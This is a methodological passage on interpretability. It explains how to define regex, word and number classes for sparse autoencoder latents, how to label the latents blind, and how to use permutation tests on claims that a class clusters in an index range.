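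Yang and colleagues caution that the one-to-one mapping comes from their supervision and need not reflect how GPT-2 organises the information. Their tests were also narrow, since every question in the six-slot experiment concerned exactly one of the six relations, and they leave natural text to future work. A slot that picks out "university" among six alternatives could still fire on unrelated content in ordinary prose.

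### Where regex and number latents would go

None of the unsupervised losses contains a term for regexes, words or numbers. If latents for one of these classes do cluster in an index range, it is probably because they share a firing rate, strength or persistence, which many unrelated latents will also share.

Matryoshka training would probably spread a class of latents across the index groups. A latent for digits in general should come before one for years in citations, just as "punctuation mark" belongs in an earlier group than "comma". Number latents would then run from the first group to the last, mixed with other latents of similar generality.

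Regexes are rare, so their latents might all be in the last group, which could easily be mistaken for a regex range. Suppose an SAE with the public set's prefix sizes has 48 regex latents (an invented number), all at index 8,192 or above. The range from there to the end has perfect coverage of the class but only 0.2% purity, because it contains 24,576 latents. A permutation test that shuffled labels across the whole SAE would put all 48 in that range only about once in a million shuffles. The result would be highly significant but would show little more than that regexes are rare.

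A temporal SAE would divide the classes differently. A regex usually spans a few tokens, so latents for its symbols probably belong in the later 80%, while a latent for programming tutorials about string matching could be in the first 20%. Both might have "regular expressions" in their automatic explanations.

A supervised SAE could have a regex slot, or a block of them, if someone supplied the labels. L_align would need changing because it assumes one concept per example, and a regex such as `order-\d{4}` contains both a word and a number. The slots would also need the same tests as any other claimed group, using regexes they weren't trained on. The training objective shows what the developers intended the slots to represent, which is a good reason to test them first, but it doesn't show whether the training worked.

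### Finding out which kind of SAE one has

Before testing a range label, it is worth checking whether the index could mean anything in the SAE concerned.

1. Read the configuration file for the exact release, layer and size. Look for prefix or group sizes, a temporal split, concept slots and the random seed. The name of the activation function doesn't settle the matter: Gemma Scope 2 combines JumpReLU with Matryoshka training, and Bussmann and colleagues used BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B. Many SAEs with either function are unordered.

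2. Find the full training loss, in the code if possible. A sum over prefixes, a term that applies to only some latents, or a term that uses labels breaks the symmetry. The paper's main formula may be incomplete, as it is for Gemma Scope 2. If the loss does define groups, compare their boundaries with the claimed range. In the public Matryoshka set, a range from 0 to 1,023 would cover the first two groups and a third of the next one, so nothing in training would explain a change in content at 1,024.

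3. Check how the developers initialised the weights. Gemma Scope 2's SAEs for instruction-tuned models started as copies of those for the base models, so the two aren't independent. Its multi-layer models started from prefixes of single-layer SAEs, taken from the earliest layer onwards. If the developers stored the latents in that order, an index range in these models could partly reflect the layer a latent came from. For replication, the collection includes SAEs with additional random seeds at some layers, for one combination of size and sparsity.

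4. Ask what happened between training and release. McDougall and colleagues rescaled the weights and folded one set of offsets into another, neither of which moves a latent. Sorting, merging or deleting latents would change the indices, and the record of this may exist only in a conversion script.

5. If the documentation leaves the question open, plot firing rate against index. A standard SAE should show no trend, and a clear decline suggests nested training or sorting. A flat plot doesn't rule out supervised slots, which may be a handful of latents at one end. Where there are known groups, a permutation test for content should shuffle labels only within each group, or among latents with similar firing rates.

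## Defining regex, word and number features so that a label can be wrong

To test whether regex latents cluster in an index range, we first have to decide which latents are regex latents. A latent that fires on every digit and nothing else is ordinarily a number latent, but someone could also call it a regex latent because the regex `\d` reproduces its firings exactly. Unless we fix the definition in advance, almost any latent in a claimed regex range can be labeled a regex latent.

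### What "regex feature" can mean

The label "regex" on an index range normally suggests that its latents fire on regexes themselves, such as `^\d{3}-\d{4}$` in a program. The later tests require this content class.

"Regex feature" can also refer to a regex that imitates a latent. *Routing Without Embeddings* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "regex features" for counts of things like commas, capitalised words and digits, which can all be high in text that contains no regex.

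A regex feature could also be a latent that makes the model write about regexes, or write them. The Llama-3.1-8B latent at index 5878 of layer 31, mentioned earlier, fits this output-side meaning. According to Neuronpedia, the ten tokens it promotes most are all forms of "regex", "pattern" or "match", not regex syntax such as a backslash or a square bracket. The latent therefore seems to promote writing about regexes rather than writing them.

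The page shows no activation examples for this latent, so a reader can't check what it fires on. In the last layer, a latent may well fire just before the word it promotes, such as on "using a" in a sentence that continues with "regex". Such a latent wouldn't count as a regex feature under a definition that requires firing inside regexes, even though "regex" describes its output well.

### Semantic regexes

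"Word feature" is just as ambiguous. It could mean a latent that responds to one exact string, to all forms of a word, or to a whole field of meaning. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked through thousands of latents on Neuronpedia and built a small language for describing the patterns they found. The language has a separate notation for each of these three meanings.

| Part | Example | What it matches |
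|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | the exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | words in the same area of meaning, such as "red" and "blue" |

Modifiers combine or restrict these parts. A context modifier, as in `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])`, matches "blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies". Parts written one after another match a sequence, a vertical bar means "or", and a question mark makes a part optional. A program can check whether text contains "color", but a person or a language model has to judge whether a word belongs to a field, so these are not regexes in the ordinary sense.

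The notation also separates different meanings of "number feature". Boggust and colleagues quote a plain-language explanation that describes a latent as responding to the sequence 54 in years, times and other numeric references. They write the same feature as `[:symbol 54:]`. The plain-language explanation suggests that the latent represents dates or quantities, while the symbol means only that it fires on the digits 54. A latent for magnitude would be different again, and should respond similarly to 53, 54 and "fifty-four".

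To test the language, Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe latents from their strongest activation examples, either as semantic regexes or in plain English. They scored the descriptions in three ways:

- The model wrote new text to fit a description, and the researchers checked whether the latent fired on it. A description that is too broad does badly here.
- The model judged whether the description matched real activation examples and random text. This penalises descriptions that are too narrow.
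- The researchers steered and ablated the latent, and the model judged which continuations fitted the description.

Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as plain language. Their evidence is strongest on the first measure, where semantic regexes scored 0.47 and the better of two plain-language methods scored 0.45 on a Gemma-2-2B SAE with about 65,000 latents. However, plain language scored higher, 0.85 to 0.79, on both versions of the matching test that used balanced accuracy.

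Semantic regexes were more consistent than plain-language descriptions. When the researchers described the same GPT-2 latent from different random samples of its examples, the semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0.0% for the plain-language methods. This comparison is somewhat unfair because plain English has many ways to say the same thing. But even the semantic regexes differed about two thirds of the time, so assigning a latent to a class from one description would be risky.

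In a study with 24 people who work in AI, participants read a description of a latent and wrote three phrases that should activate it, plus one near miss that shouldn't. Semantic regexes did at least as well as plain language on 9 of 12 latents. For a latent that fires on times followed by "p.m.", one participant read the plain description as covering any evening time and left out "p.m.". Short descriptions could also mislead. Many people given `[:field days of the week:]` wrote just "Monday", which activated the latent only slightly because it responds mainly to days within full sentences.

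Near misses help define classes too, because they make the rule's author say what would count against it. The rule should also settle details that the notation leaves open, such as whether `[:symbol fruit:]` covers "Fruit".

### Ordinary regexes that imitate latents

Lu and colleagues wanted to use regexes, rather than a neural network, to help choose which language model should answer a query. They sorted the 16,384 latents of an SAE on the last layer of Gemma-2-2B into 128 families with correlated activity across documents. Claude Opus 5 wrote three candidate regexes per family, received their scores, and wrote three more. The researchers kept the best of the six.

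The score compares two numbers for each document: the regex's output, usually a count of its matches, and the number of times latents in the family fire. Kendall's tau-b measures how far these put the documents in the same order:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

C is the number of document pairs that the regex and the latents put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. T₁ counts pairs tied only on the regex, and T₂ counts pairs tied only on the latents. In an invented example, a regex gives 0, 2, 5 and 9 on four documents, and the family of latents fires 12, 7, 30 and 41 times. Only the first two documents are in opposite orders, so C = 5, D = 1 and τ_b = 4/6, or about 0.67.

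On documents not used to write or choose the regexes, the average was 0.47. Without ties, this would mean that the regex and the family put about 74% of document pairs in the same order. The average was 0.39 when the model got no feedback on its first attempts. Regexes written with no information about the latents still reached 0.29 after the researchers paired them with families as favourably as possible. Document length may explain part of this, since longer documents contain more of nearly everything and 124 of the 128 regexes return plain counts.

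Even a high score wouldn't show that the regex matches the tokens on which the latents fire, because the comparison is between whole documents. It would also show little about any single latent, because a family may have up to 439 members. Three families have the same regex, `\d`, so a regex doesn't uniquely identify a family.

The instructions also told Claude not to use ordinary words in a regex. It could use punctuation, digits, capital letters and programming keywords, but not a pattern such as `seven|eight`. For a family of latents for number words, Claude could therefore only write a regex that matched something that tends to accompany those words.

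Lu and colleagues sorted the regexes into categories before numbering them, so "Numbers" covers f77 to f82 and "Code" covers f97 to f128. Like Sandoval's F00 to F19, these numbers are not latent indices. More than a dozen regexes outside "Numbers" also match digits.

### Written rules for the three classes

The rules below are one workable choice. They cover the text a latent fires on, so a claim about output would need separate rules.

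| Class | What counts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Regex | Any token inside a pattern that a program uses to match text, including letters and digits | The word "regex", prose about patterns, file wildcards such as `*.txt` |
| Number | Outside regexes, any numeral in digits, with its separators, and any spelled-out number | "several", "one" used as a pronoun |
| Word | Outside regexes and numbers, all forms of one dictionary word, in upper or lower case | Related words, the same letters inside another word |

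A latent gets a class label if at least 80% of a sample of its firings belong to that class. For the word class, those firings must all be on forms of the same word. If no single class reaches 80% but two or three together do, the label is "mixed". All other latents are labelled "none". The 80% cutoff is arbitrary, but it needs to be set before labelling starts.

The word class is narrow because, if any alphabetic token counted, nearly every latent that fires on prose would qualify, and a claimed "word range" could hardly be wrong. Under the narrower rule, a latent for colours in general is labelled "none". Anyone who wants to claim a range of latents for fields of meaning can add a class for them, with its own near misses.

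Some cases depend heavily on which meaning of "number" one has in mind.

| Text | Written in digits? | A quantity? | Class under these rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in `\d{3}` | Yes | Yes | Regex |
| "seven" in "seven days" | No | Yes | Number |
| 1954 as a year | Yes | No | Number |
| 3.11.2 as a software version | Yes | No | Number |
| 12,480 as a population | Yes | Yes | Number, counted once |

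The 3 in `\d{3}` is a quantity because it specifies how many digits to match, but it counts as regex text here because regexes take priority. A latent that fires on every 3 is still a number latent, since most of its firings will be outside regexes. An experimenter who tested it only on regexes would see it fire on every `\d{3}` and could easily mistake it for a regex latent.

A latent that fires only on "seven" counts as a number latent, though it also fits the definition of a word latent. Testing it on "7" and "eight" helps clarify what it represents. If it also fires on "7", it may represent the value, and if it fires on "eight", it may represent number words. Labellers should record these details so that someone who prefers another definition can redo the count.

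Years and version numbers are written in digits but don't represent quantities. Lu and colleagues' "Script" category includes a regex that matches years from 1600 to 2099, but also Roman numerals and accented letters. A latent that fired on all of these would probably be labeled "mixed" or "none" here. A latent that fires only on years would be a number latent, but it would be poor evidence for a claim that its index range represents quantities.

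A model may split a long number such as 12,480 into "12", a comma and "480", or into single characters. A latent that fires only on the last piece of each number covers every number but perhaps only a third of the number tokens. Coverage should therefore count whole numbers rather than tokens. Regexes that imitate latents have the same problem. In "Add 17 and 8.", `\d` matches three digits, but the text contains two numbers.

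### Blind labelling and Cohen's kappa

Even with written rules, some latents are hard to classify. If labellers know that a borderline latent is inside the claimed regex range, they are more likely to call it a regex latent, which would create the clustering being tested for. They should therefore see latents from the whole SAE in random order, without their indices. Ordinary Neuronpedia pages show the index, so someone other than the labellers has to export the activation examples first. The export should also leave out automatic explanations, which can be wrong and would influence every labeller in the same way.

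Two people then label each latent independently, and a third settles disagreements. The reported agreement should be the level before the third person steps in. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, used a similar procedure to sort SAE latents into categories such as positive and negative behaviours. Their two experts agreed on 84.2% of latents, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. The experts could choose "Uncategorized" when the examples supported no single interpretation.

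Kappa corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement. To get p_e, the chance agreement, we multiply the two labellers' shares for each class and add up the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The figures from Mai and colleagues imply a chance agreement of about 0.25, since (0.842 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) is about 0.79.

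A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are correct. Mai and colleagues' two experts had both seen category suggestions from GPT-4o, and a shared suggestion can produce agreement even when it is wrong. People labelling a claimed regex range could avoid this problem by using only the activation examples and the written rules.

Kappa is especially useful for rare classes. Suppose two people label 100 latents, and each calls five of them regex latents, but they agree on only two (these numbers are also invented). They also agree that 92 others are not regex latents, so their overall agreement is 94%. Chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, which gives a kappa of only about 0.37. Frequent, easy labels can hide this disagreement in a single kappa for all classes, so a study should report a separate kappa for the regex class. If it is low, the labellers should clarify the rule and try it on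 latents they haven't yet seen.

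## Labelling latents from activation examples

After writing the class rules and hiding the indices from the labellers, researchers must choose which text to show them. Judging a latent only by the few passages on which it fires most strongly, as people often do, can make it look much more consistent than it is. Labellers therefore also need passages on which it fires more weakly, near misses, and fresh text on which to check the label.

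### Collecting the examples

The text should be varied enough to contain all three classes. For the GPT-2 small SAEs, Neuronpedia lists a sample of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. These roughly 3.1 million tokens probably include very few regexes. A search for regex latents should therefore add source code and programming forums, but keep them separate from the ordinary sample for a reason explained below.

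Some latents fire too rarely in any text to be labelled from examples. In the SAE with 4,096 latents, Bricken and colleagues found 168 that never fired in 100 million examples and 292 that fired less than once per million. They left both groups out of their analysis. A test of an index range should include such latents in the total as unlabelled, because otherwise a range with three regex latents and a thousand silent ones would count as 100% regex.

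The examples should also cover all activation strengths. Bricken and colleagues divided the span from zero to each latent's maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them, because many neurons that respond to unrelated things look consistent in their strongest examples. A blinded team member scored how well 412 intervals fitted a single interpretation. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons, and intervals of stronger activation fitted better than weaker ones.

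Near misses show where a latent does not activate. When Bricken and colleagues asked Claude to explain a latent, they gave it 49 examples, including five random passages and ten in which the latent's top tokens appeared in other contexts. The class rules already list some near misses. Others worth adding are the Windows path `C:\data` and the mathematical interval `[0, 1]` for a supposed regex latent, and the Roman numeral in "Henry VIII" for a number latent.

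The labellers mark each firing as inside or outside the class and apply the 80% rule. They then repeat the count on passages that were not used to choose the label.

### Precision and sensitivity

Precision is the share of a latent's firings that belong to the class. For a single latent, this is the same as purity. Sensitivity is the share of the class's occurrences on which the latent fires.

As an invented example, suppose a latent that seems to be a number latent fires 1,000 times in a text sample containing 2,000 numbers, with a maximum activation of 10.

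| Activation | Firings | On numbers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 2 to 5 | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| Below 2 | 600 | 330 | 55% |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |

The twenty strongest examples are all numbers, so a page that showed only those would make the label look perfect. The latent's overall precision is 70%, which is too low for the number class under the 80% rule. If the latent fires at most once per number, its sensitivity is 700/2,000, or 35%.

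Sampling evenly across strengths can inflate the average. If a labeller reads 50 examples from each band and takes the plain average, the result is (100 + 90 + 55)/3, or about 82%, and the latent passes. Weighting each band by its number of firings corrects the average to 70%.

Labellers could also weight each firing by its strength. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations have larger effects on the model's predictions, so interpreting them correctly matters most. If the average activations in the three bands are 7, 3 and 1, about 84% of the total activation falls on numbers, and the latent passes again. Either weighting is defensible, but labellers should choose one before they see the results.

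The 35% sensitivity could also be an average over very different kinds of numbers. Suppose 800 of the 2,000 numbers are years, and the latent fires on 680 of those but on only 20 of the other 1,200 numbers. Its sensitivity is then 85% for years and under 2% for everything else. The label "number" would be too broad for this latent even if its precision were higher.

Precision also depends on how common the class is in the text. Suppose a latent fires on 90% of regex tokens and 0.1% of all other tokens. If half the tokens in the test set come from regexes, its precision is 99.9%. If one token in 10,000 does, which may be closer to ordinary text, its precision is about 8%, because false activations far outnumber correct ones. The extra code and forum posts are useful for measuring sensitivity, but they need to be kept separate because precision should be measured on text in its natural proportions.

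### Computable stand-ins

Labelling thousands of firings by hand is slow. For a few latents, Bricken and colleagues used a program instead, which scored how typical a piece of text was of the supposed class. They call these scores proxies, and the same approach would suit regex and number latents. The score for a string s is

score(s) = log [ P(s | class) / P(s) ]

P(s) is the product of the ordinary frequencies of the string's tokens. For base64, P(s | class) is the product of one factor per character, which is 1/64 for characters in the base64 alphabet and 10⁻¹⁰ for all others. For DNA, each of the letters A, T, C and G has probability 1/4. At each token, the program takes the highest score among strings that end there.

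Suppose, for illustration, that "fr" makes up one token in 50,000 and "the" one in 1,000. The score for "fr" is log[(1/64)² × 50,000], or about 2.5, and for "the" it is log[(1/64)³ × 1,000], or about −5.6. The program therefore treats "fr" as weak evidence of base64 and "the" as evidence against it. A simple check of the characters could not distinguish the two, because both consist entirely of base64 characters.

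For Arabic and Hebrew, the program mainly used the Unicode blocks that contain each script's characters. Bricken and colleagues then measured the correlation between each proxy and the matching latent.

| Latent | Correlation | A source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | The stand-in misses sequences with spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other latents fire on some prefixes and on parts of split characters |
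| Hebrew | 0.55 | Another latent fires on the first part of split characters |
| Base64 | 0.38 | The stand-in also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent |

A low correlation could come from a flaw in the latent or in the stand-in, and you have to read the examples where they disagree to tell which. For DNA, Bricken and colleagues looked at a random set of these examples. In all but two, the latent indicated a DNA sequence that the stand-in had missed, such as "TGG AGT", which contains a space. The latent also fired on the punctuation just before the DNA letters in "5'-TCT". Counting all these cases as errors would have made the latent seem much less precise than it was.

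They also admit they picked these latents because the classes were easy to compute. A program could not easily recognise text about fantasy games, for example.

Numbers are easy by this standard because a program can find digits and words from a list of number words, although a person would have to decide whether "one" is a pronoun. Regexes are harder. In source code, a program can mark every token inside a string passed to a function such as Python's `re.search`, but it would miss regexes quoted in a forum post, so some of the latent's correct firings would be counted as errors.

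### Sensitivity on generated text

Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity without defining a class. For each latent, they collected 15 passages on which it fired: the ten with the strongest activations and five sampled with more weight on strong activations. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini, asked for ten new texts with the same properties, and counted how many made the latent fire. They left out any written description of the latent because, in early trials, adding an automatically generated one made the new texts less likely to activate it.

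Most latents did well on the new texts, but some that looked easy to interpret did not. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about a million latents, 1,347 of the latents tested had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth.

There is fairly convincing evidence that the failures weren't caused by poor imitations from the language model. Tian and colleagues had people compare 62 of the failed texts with real examples, without saying which was which. The raters judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the latent's examples, compared with 83% of 24 passages on which the latent did fire. However, of the eight latents with high interpretability scores that never fired on the new texts, three may have failed to fire because the key words came at the very start, with no context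 before them.

The test also leaves out many latents. A latent must have 15 examples from two million tokens, and at least 90% of the passages must still activate it after being cut to ten tokens on either side. These filters removed 51% of latents in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 79% in those with a million. They would probably often remove regex latents, since regexes are rare and the opening of a long one may lie more than ten tokens back.

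Among the latents that remained, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in the smaller SAEs to 0.85–0.87 in the largest. One known cause of low sensitivity is the pressure against general latents described earlier. For example, a latent for numbers might fail to activate on years once the SAE has a separate latent for years. Low sensitivity in one latent therefore does not count against a claimed group if the latents in the group together cover the class.

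Tian and colleagues' measure also differs from sensitivity to a content class. A latent that fires on every year and nothing else would score 1.0 on their test even if it fired on only a small share of all numbers, because the generated texts would all contain years.

### Labels that the examples don't support

Automatic explanations can save a labeller time, but they are unreliable enough to need checking. Neuronpedia gives two explanations, from different language models, for the latent at index 14905 in the SAE for layer 9 of GPT-2 small. One is "numeric ranges presented in a specific format", and the other is about negative or critical language, particularly concerning statistics and assessments. A labeller could classify the latent as a number latent based on the first explanation, but would label it "none" based on the second.

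The eight output tokens that the latent promotes most run from "two" to "nine", which supports the number interpretation. They also suggest a third possibility, that the latent may fire partway through spelled-out numbers. GPT-2 usually includes a word's preceding space in the token, but these tokens have no space, so they would fit best after a hyphen, as in "twenty-five". The latent's page shows no activation examples, even though a latent with its density of 0.033% would fire about a thousand times in 3.1 million tokens. One could settle the question by running the latent on passages with "twenty-five", passages with ranges such as "10-15", and harsh reviews without numbers.

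The layer-7 latent at index 1349, mentioned earlier for its explanation about numeric ranges, has a second explanation on Neuronpedia about phrases that describe a variety of options. It promotes "ranging" and "spanning", which would fit both explanations. Near misses could separate the two, for example by comparing the latent's activation on "topics ranging from art to law" with its activation on "ages ranging from 5 to 12", since only the second phrase contains numbers.

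Swift and Psounis (2026) ran into the same problem in *Follow the Features*, where they used latents from Gemma Scope 2 to choose training examples for language models. They looked up the four latents that their method ranked highest. Three had no activation examples on Neuronpedia, and one of those had no explanation either. The fourth, at index 480, had the explanation "numbers after quotes", but its strongest examples were spaces before numbers and the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's". Swift and Psounis doubt that the explanation fits. (An apostrophe can be the same character as a single quotation mark, which may be where "quotes" came from.)

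Neither the spaces nor the apostrophes are part of a number, so on these examples the latent would not belong to the number class. Searching the explanations for the word "number" would still put it there. If a range label came from such a search, the labellers should redo it from the activation examples.

### Choosing and testing on the same text

With tens of thousands of latents, some will seem to match any small set of texts by chance. *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, a hobbyist's post about GPT-2 small, shows how this can happen. Its author ran SAEs with 24,576 latents on 70 texts, ten in each of seven categories such as Python code, URLs and formal prose. For each category, the author took the five latents with the highest peak activations and then chose the most selective of the five, using the score

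score = n_in − n_out

where n_in is the number of texts in the category on which the latent exceeded an activation of 5, and n_out is the number outside it. Any latent with a positive score counted as a specialist. The post reports a specialist for all seven categories at every layer tested. (LessWrong, the forum that received the post, rejected it automatically under its rule against work that relies on language models, which is another reason for caution.)

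A positive score is weak evidence that a latent specializes in a category. A latent that fires strongly on one text and no others scores 1, so a latent for an unusual surname could be labelled the specialist for formal prose. Four of the seven categories scored only 1 or 2. The scores of 5 to 10 for mathematics, Python and social media posts are more persuasive, but the author used the same 70 texts to choose the latents and to score them.

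The risk of a chance match grows with the number of latents searched. If all 24,576 latents in an SAE were unrelated to the categories, and each fired strongly on five of the 70 texts at random, about 26 would score 3 for any given category, with four texts inside it and one outside. The chance that at least one latent scored a perfect 5 for that category would be about 40%. On 70 new texts, the same latents would average about −3.6, because most texts are outside the category.

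Researchers should choose latents using one set of texts and report scores only from another. The second set should come from different documents, because two passages from one program may share the variable name that makes a latent fire.

The post also illustrates why labellers should look at single tokens. The mathematics specialist was the latent that best matched the mathematics texts, but it fired on symbols such as +, = and ^, including those in Python code. "Arithmetic operators" therefore described its firings better than "mathematics".

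### Detection scoring and the random baseline

Detection scoring tests an explanation by giving it to a language model with a mixture of passages and asking the model to identify those on which the latent fires. A variant called fuzzing marks particular tokens in each passage, and the model judges whether the latent fires on the marked tokens. For a latent that fires on years, the correct mark in "In 1954 she bought 12 books" is on 1954, not 12.

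Researchers often summarise the answers with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The result depends heavily on the negative examples. Suppose a latent fires only on years, and its explanation is "numbers". If the ten negative passages are random prose and one of them contains a number, a model following the explanation will classify 19 of 20 passages correctly. If all ten negatives contain prices or version numbers, it will get only ten right. Near misses are therefore as important for automatic scoring as for human labellers. The AUROC also does not depend on how common the class is, so a regex latent could have a high AUROC and still have very low precision in ordinary text.

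A high explanation score doesn't show that the model learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 latents from each SAE and score the explanations by fuzzing. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

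The finding is less clear for small models. Heap and colleagues found lower scores for the random versions of Pythia-70M, and Bricken and colleagues had found that automated scores differed between trained and random one-layer models. But most of the SAEs that people label come from larger models, where the scores seem to differ least.

Random weights can yield latents that are easy to explain because the same token still produces similar activations each time. In the random models, Heap and colleagues found latents for single tokens such as "papers", "small" and "tasks". To measure this, they calculated how a latent's total activation was spread over different tokens:

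H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of the activation that falls on token t. With base-2 logarithms, H is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and 2 if it is spread evenly over four. H rose from earlier to later layers in trained models and generally stayed lower in random models. Some latents in trained models had a high H and a high score, which suggests they responded to something that different tokens had in common.

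Single-token latents from a random model would be labelled as word latents, so a study of a claimed word range should train a second SAE on a randomised copy of the model, mix its latents with those of the original SAE before labelling, and report how many latents from each SAE receive each label. Number latents need the same comparison, since a latent for the token "7" is no more complicated than one for "papers". The equivalent for regexes would be a latent for a common token such as `\d`.

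A latent's automatic explanation may be wrong even when the latent is simple. In a randomised Pythia-6.9B, the top examples of one latent all contained the token "lat", as in "latimes" and "superlativeness", but its explanation described common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives in various contexts.

### Inserting trigger tokens

A latent that detects one token can be told apart from one that responds to a whole class by moving the token. First, find the tokens on which the latent fires most strongly. Then insert them into text outside the class, and also write examples of the class that don't use them. For a supposed regex latent whose top token is `\d`, the results might look like this (the percentages are invented, and give the share of passages on which the latent fires):

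| | With `\d` | Without `\d` |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a regex | 96% | 7% |
| Outside a regex | 93% | 1% |

This latent detects `\d`, and whether the token is in a regex makes almost no difference. A latent for regexes in general would have high figures across the top row and low ones across the bottom.

The insertions need a control, because any out-of-place token could disturb the model's activations. The experimenter should insert unrelated tokens at the same positions and check that the latent does not activate. Inserting tokens well into a passage is also better, because Tian and colleagues found more failures when little text preceded the key words.

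The `\d` latent could still pass the 80% rule, because `\d` seldom appears outside a regex in natural text. Calling it a regex latent would be accurate for most text, but a monitor that relied on the latent would miss regexes without `\d`, such as `^(cat|dog)$`.

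## Testing whether a content class is concentrated in an index range

After two people have labelled latents without seeing the indices, someone can put the indices back and count the regex latents in the claimed range. To interpret that count, we need to know how high it would be if the numbering were unrelated to content. This expected count depends on how common regex latents are in the whole SAE and on whether anyone looked at the labels before choosing the range.

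### Running the test

1. Write down the class and the first and last index of the range before labelling starts. If the claim came from browsing, leave out the latents that inspired it, since they can't also count as independent evidence for it.

2. Draw latents at random from inside the range and from outside it, mix them, and label them blind. Latents that never fire stay in the sample as unlabelled.

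3. Compare the share of regex latents inside the range with the share outside.

4. Shuffle the labels over the sampled indices many times, and count how often a shuffle gives a difference at least as large as the real one.

5. Repeat the whole procedure on an SAE trained from another random seed.

Suppose the labellers find 14 regex latents among 200 from inside the range and 4 among 200 from outside it (these numbers are invented). The shares are 7% and 2%. For the shuffles, we keep the 400 indices where they are and deal out the 18 regex labels at random. About 1.4% of shuffles put 14 or more of them inside the range. If b out of B shuffles do at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is

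p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

The added ones count the real arrangement as one of the possible shuffles. With 9,999 shuffles, p can't fall below 0.0001.

The comparison is fair for a standard SAE because training favours no order, so if the labels were assigned blind, every shuffle was as likely as the arrangement we got. (In an SAE with known index groups, the shuffles have to stay within each group.)

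A sample of this size can only detect a strong concentration. If the outside sample has 4 regex latents, the inside sample needs about 12 for p to fall below 0.05. The proportion of regex latents would need to be roughly three times as high in the range as in the rest of the SAE, and smaller differences would usually go undetected.

### A block with 29 regex latents

Now suppose someone has labelled every latent in an SAE with 24,576 latents, and 480 of them are regex latents. (This SAE is also invented.) Divide the indices into 24 blocks of 1,024. If position has nothing to do with content, a block holds 480/24 = 20 regex latents on average. With N latents in total, n in a block, and a share q = 480/24,576 that are regex latents, the standard deviation is

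√( n q (1 − q) (N − n)/(N − 1) ) = √18.8 ≈ 4.3

One block has 29 regex features, about two standard deviations above the average. A block chosen beforehand would reach 29 only about 3% of the time, so someone who reported only this block could make a decent case for a regex range.

But with 24 blocks, at least one reaches 29 regex latents in about half of all shuffles. A simple correction is to multiply the p-value by the number of blocks, which turns 0.03 into about 0.7. By this standard, a block is notable only if it has about 34 or more regex latents.

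The table compares three counts. The last column is for a window of 1,024 indices that can start anywhere, and its values come from a standard approximation.

| Regex latents | Purity | Coverage | Chance for one block fixed beforehand | Chance for any of 24 blocks | Chance for any window of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2.8% | 6% | 3% | about 50% | about 90% |
| 34 | 3.3% | 7% | 0.2% | about 5% | about 25% |
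| 300 | 29% | 63% | practically zero | practically zero | practically zero |

A block with 300 regex latents is 65 standard deviations above the average, so it would stand out no matter how many blocks were searched. It would also be easy to detect without labelling the whole SAE, because samples of 200 latents from inside and outside the block would contain about 59 and 2 regex latents. For the block with 29, the samples would contain about 6 and 4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

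Even with 300 regex latents in the block, the other 724 latents there, about seven in ten, are something else, and 180 regex latents are in other blocks. A small p-value is evidence that regex latents are concentrated in the block, but it doesn't measure what share of the block's latents are regex latents or what share of all regex latents are in the block. A report of the test should therefore give purity and coverage next to the p-value.

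### When someone chose the edges after seeing the labels

People usually propose a range after seeing a few regex latents close together and drawing the edges around them, rather than by taking one of 24 equal blocks. Because the edges are chosen to fit the labels, the ordinary test gives a p-value that is too small.

Another invented example, this one very small, shows how much choosing the range after looking at the data changes the p-value. Three of eight latents are regex latents, at indices 0, 1 and 2. There are 56 ways to place three labels on eight latents. If someone had named the range 0 to 2 in advance, only one of the 56 would fit it perfectly, so p = 1/56, or about 0.02. If they looked first and would have accepted any three consecutive indices, six arrangements would count, so the correct value is 6/56, or about 0.11.

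For a real SAE, a computer can run the same kind of test. It slides a window of 1,024 indices along the whole SAE and records the highest count of regex latents, then shuffles the labels many times and repeats the search after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose highest count is at least as high as the real one, with the same added ones as before. In the invented SAE with 480 regex latents, the best window in a typical shuffle holds about 32, and about one shuffle in twenty has a window with 37 or more. A count of 34 would be good evidence of concentration if the range had been fixed beforehand, but it is unremarkable for the best window in the whole SAE.

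If the length of the range was also not fixed in advance, raw counts are not comparable, because longer windows tend to hold more regex latents. Instead, one can treat each window as if it had been fixed in advance and calculate the probability of a count at least as high as the one observed, then compare the smallest of these probabilities with the smallest from each shuffle. Setting a minimum length is also sensible, because with 480 regex latents among 24,576, chance alone gives about nine pairs at consecutive indices, and each pair could otherwise be called a range.

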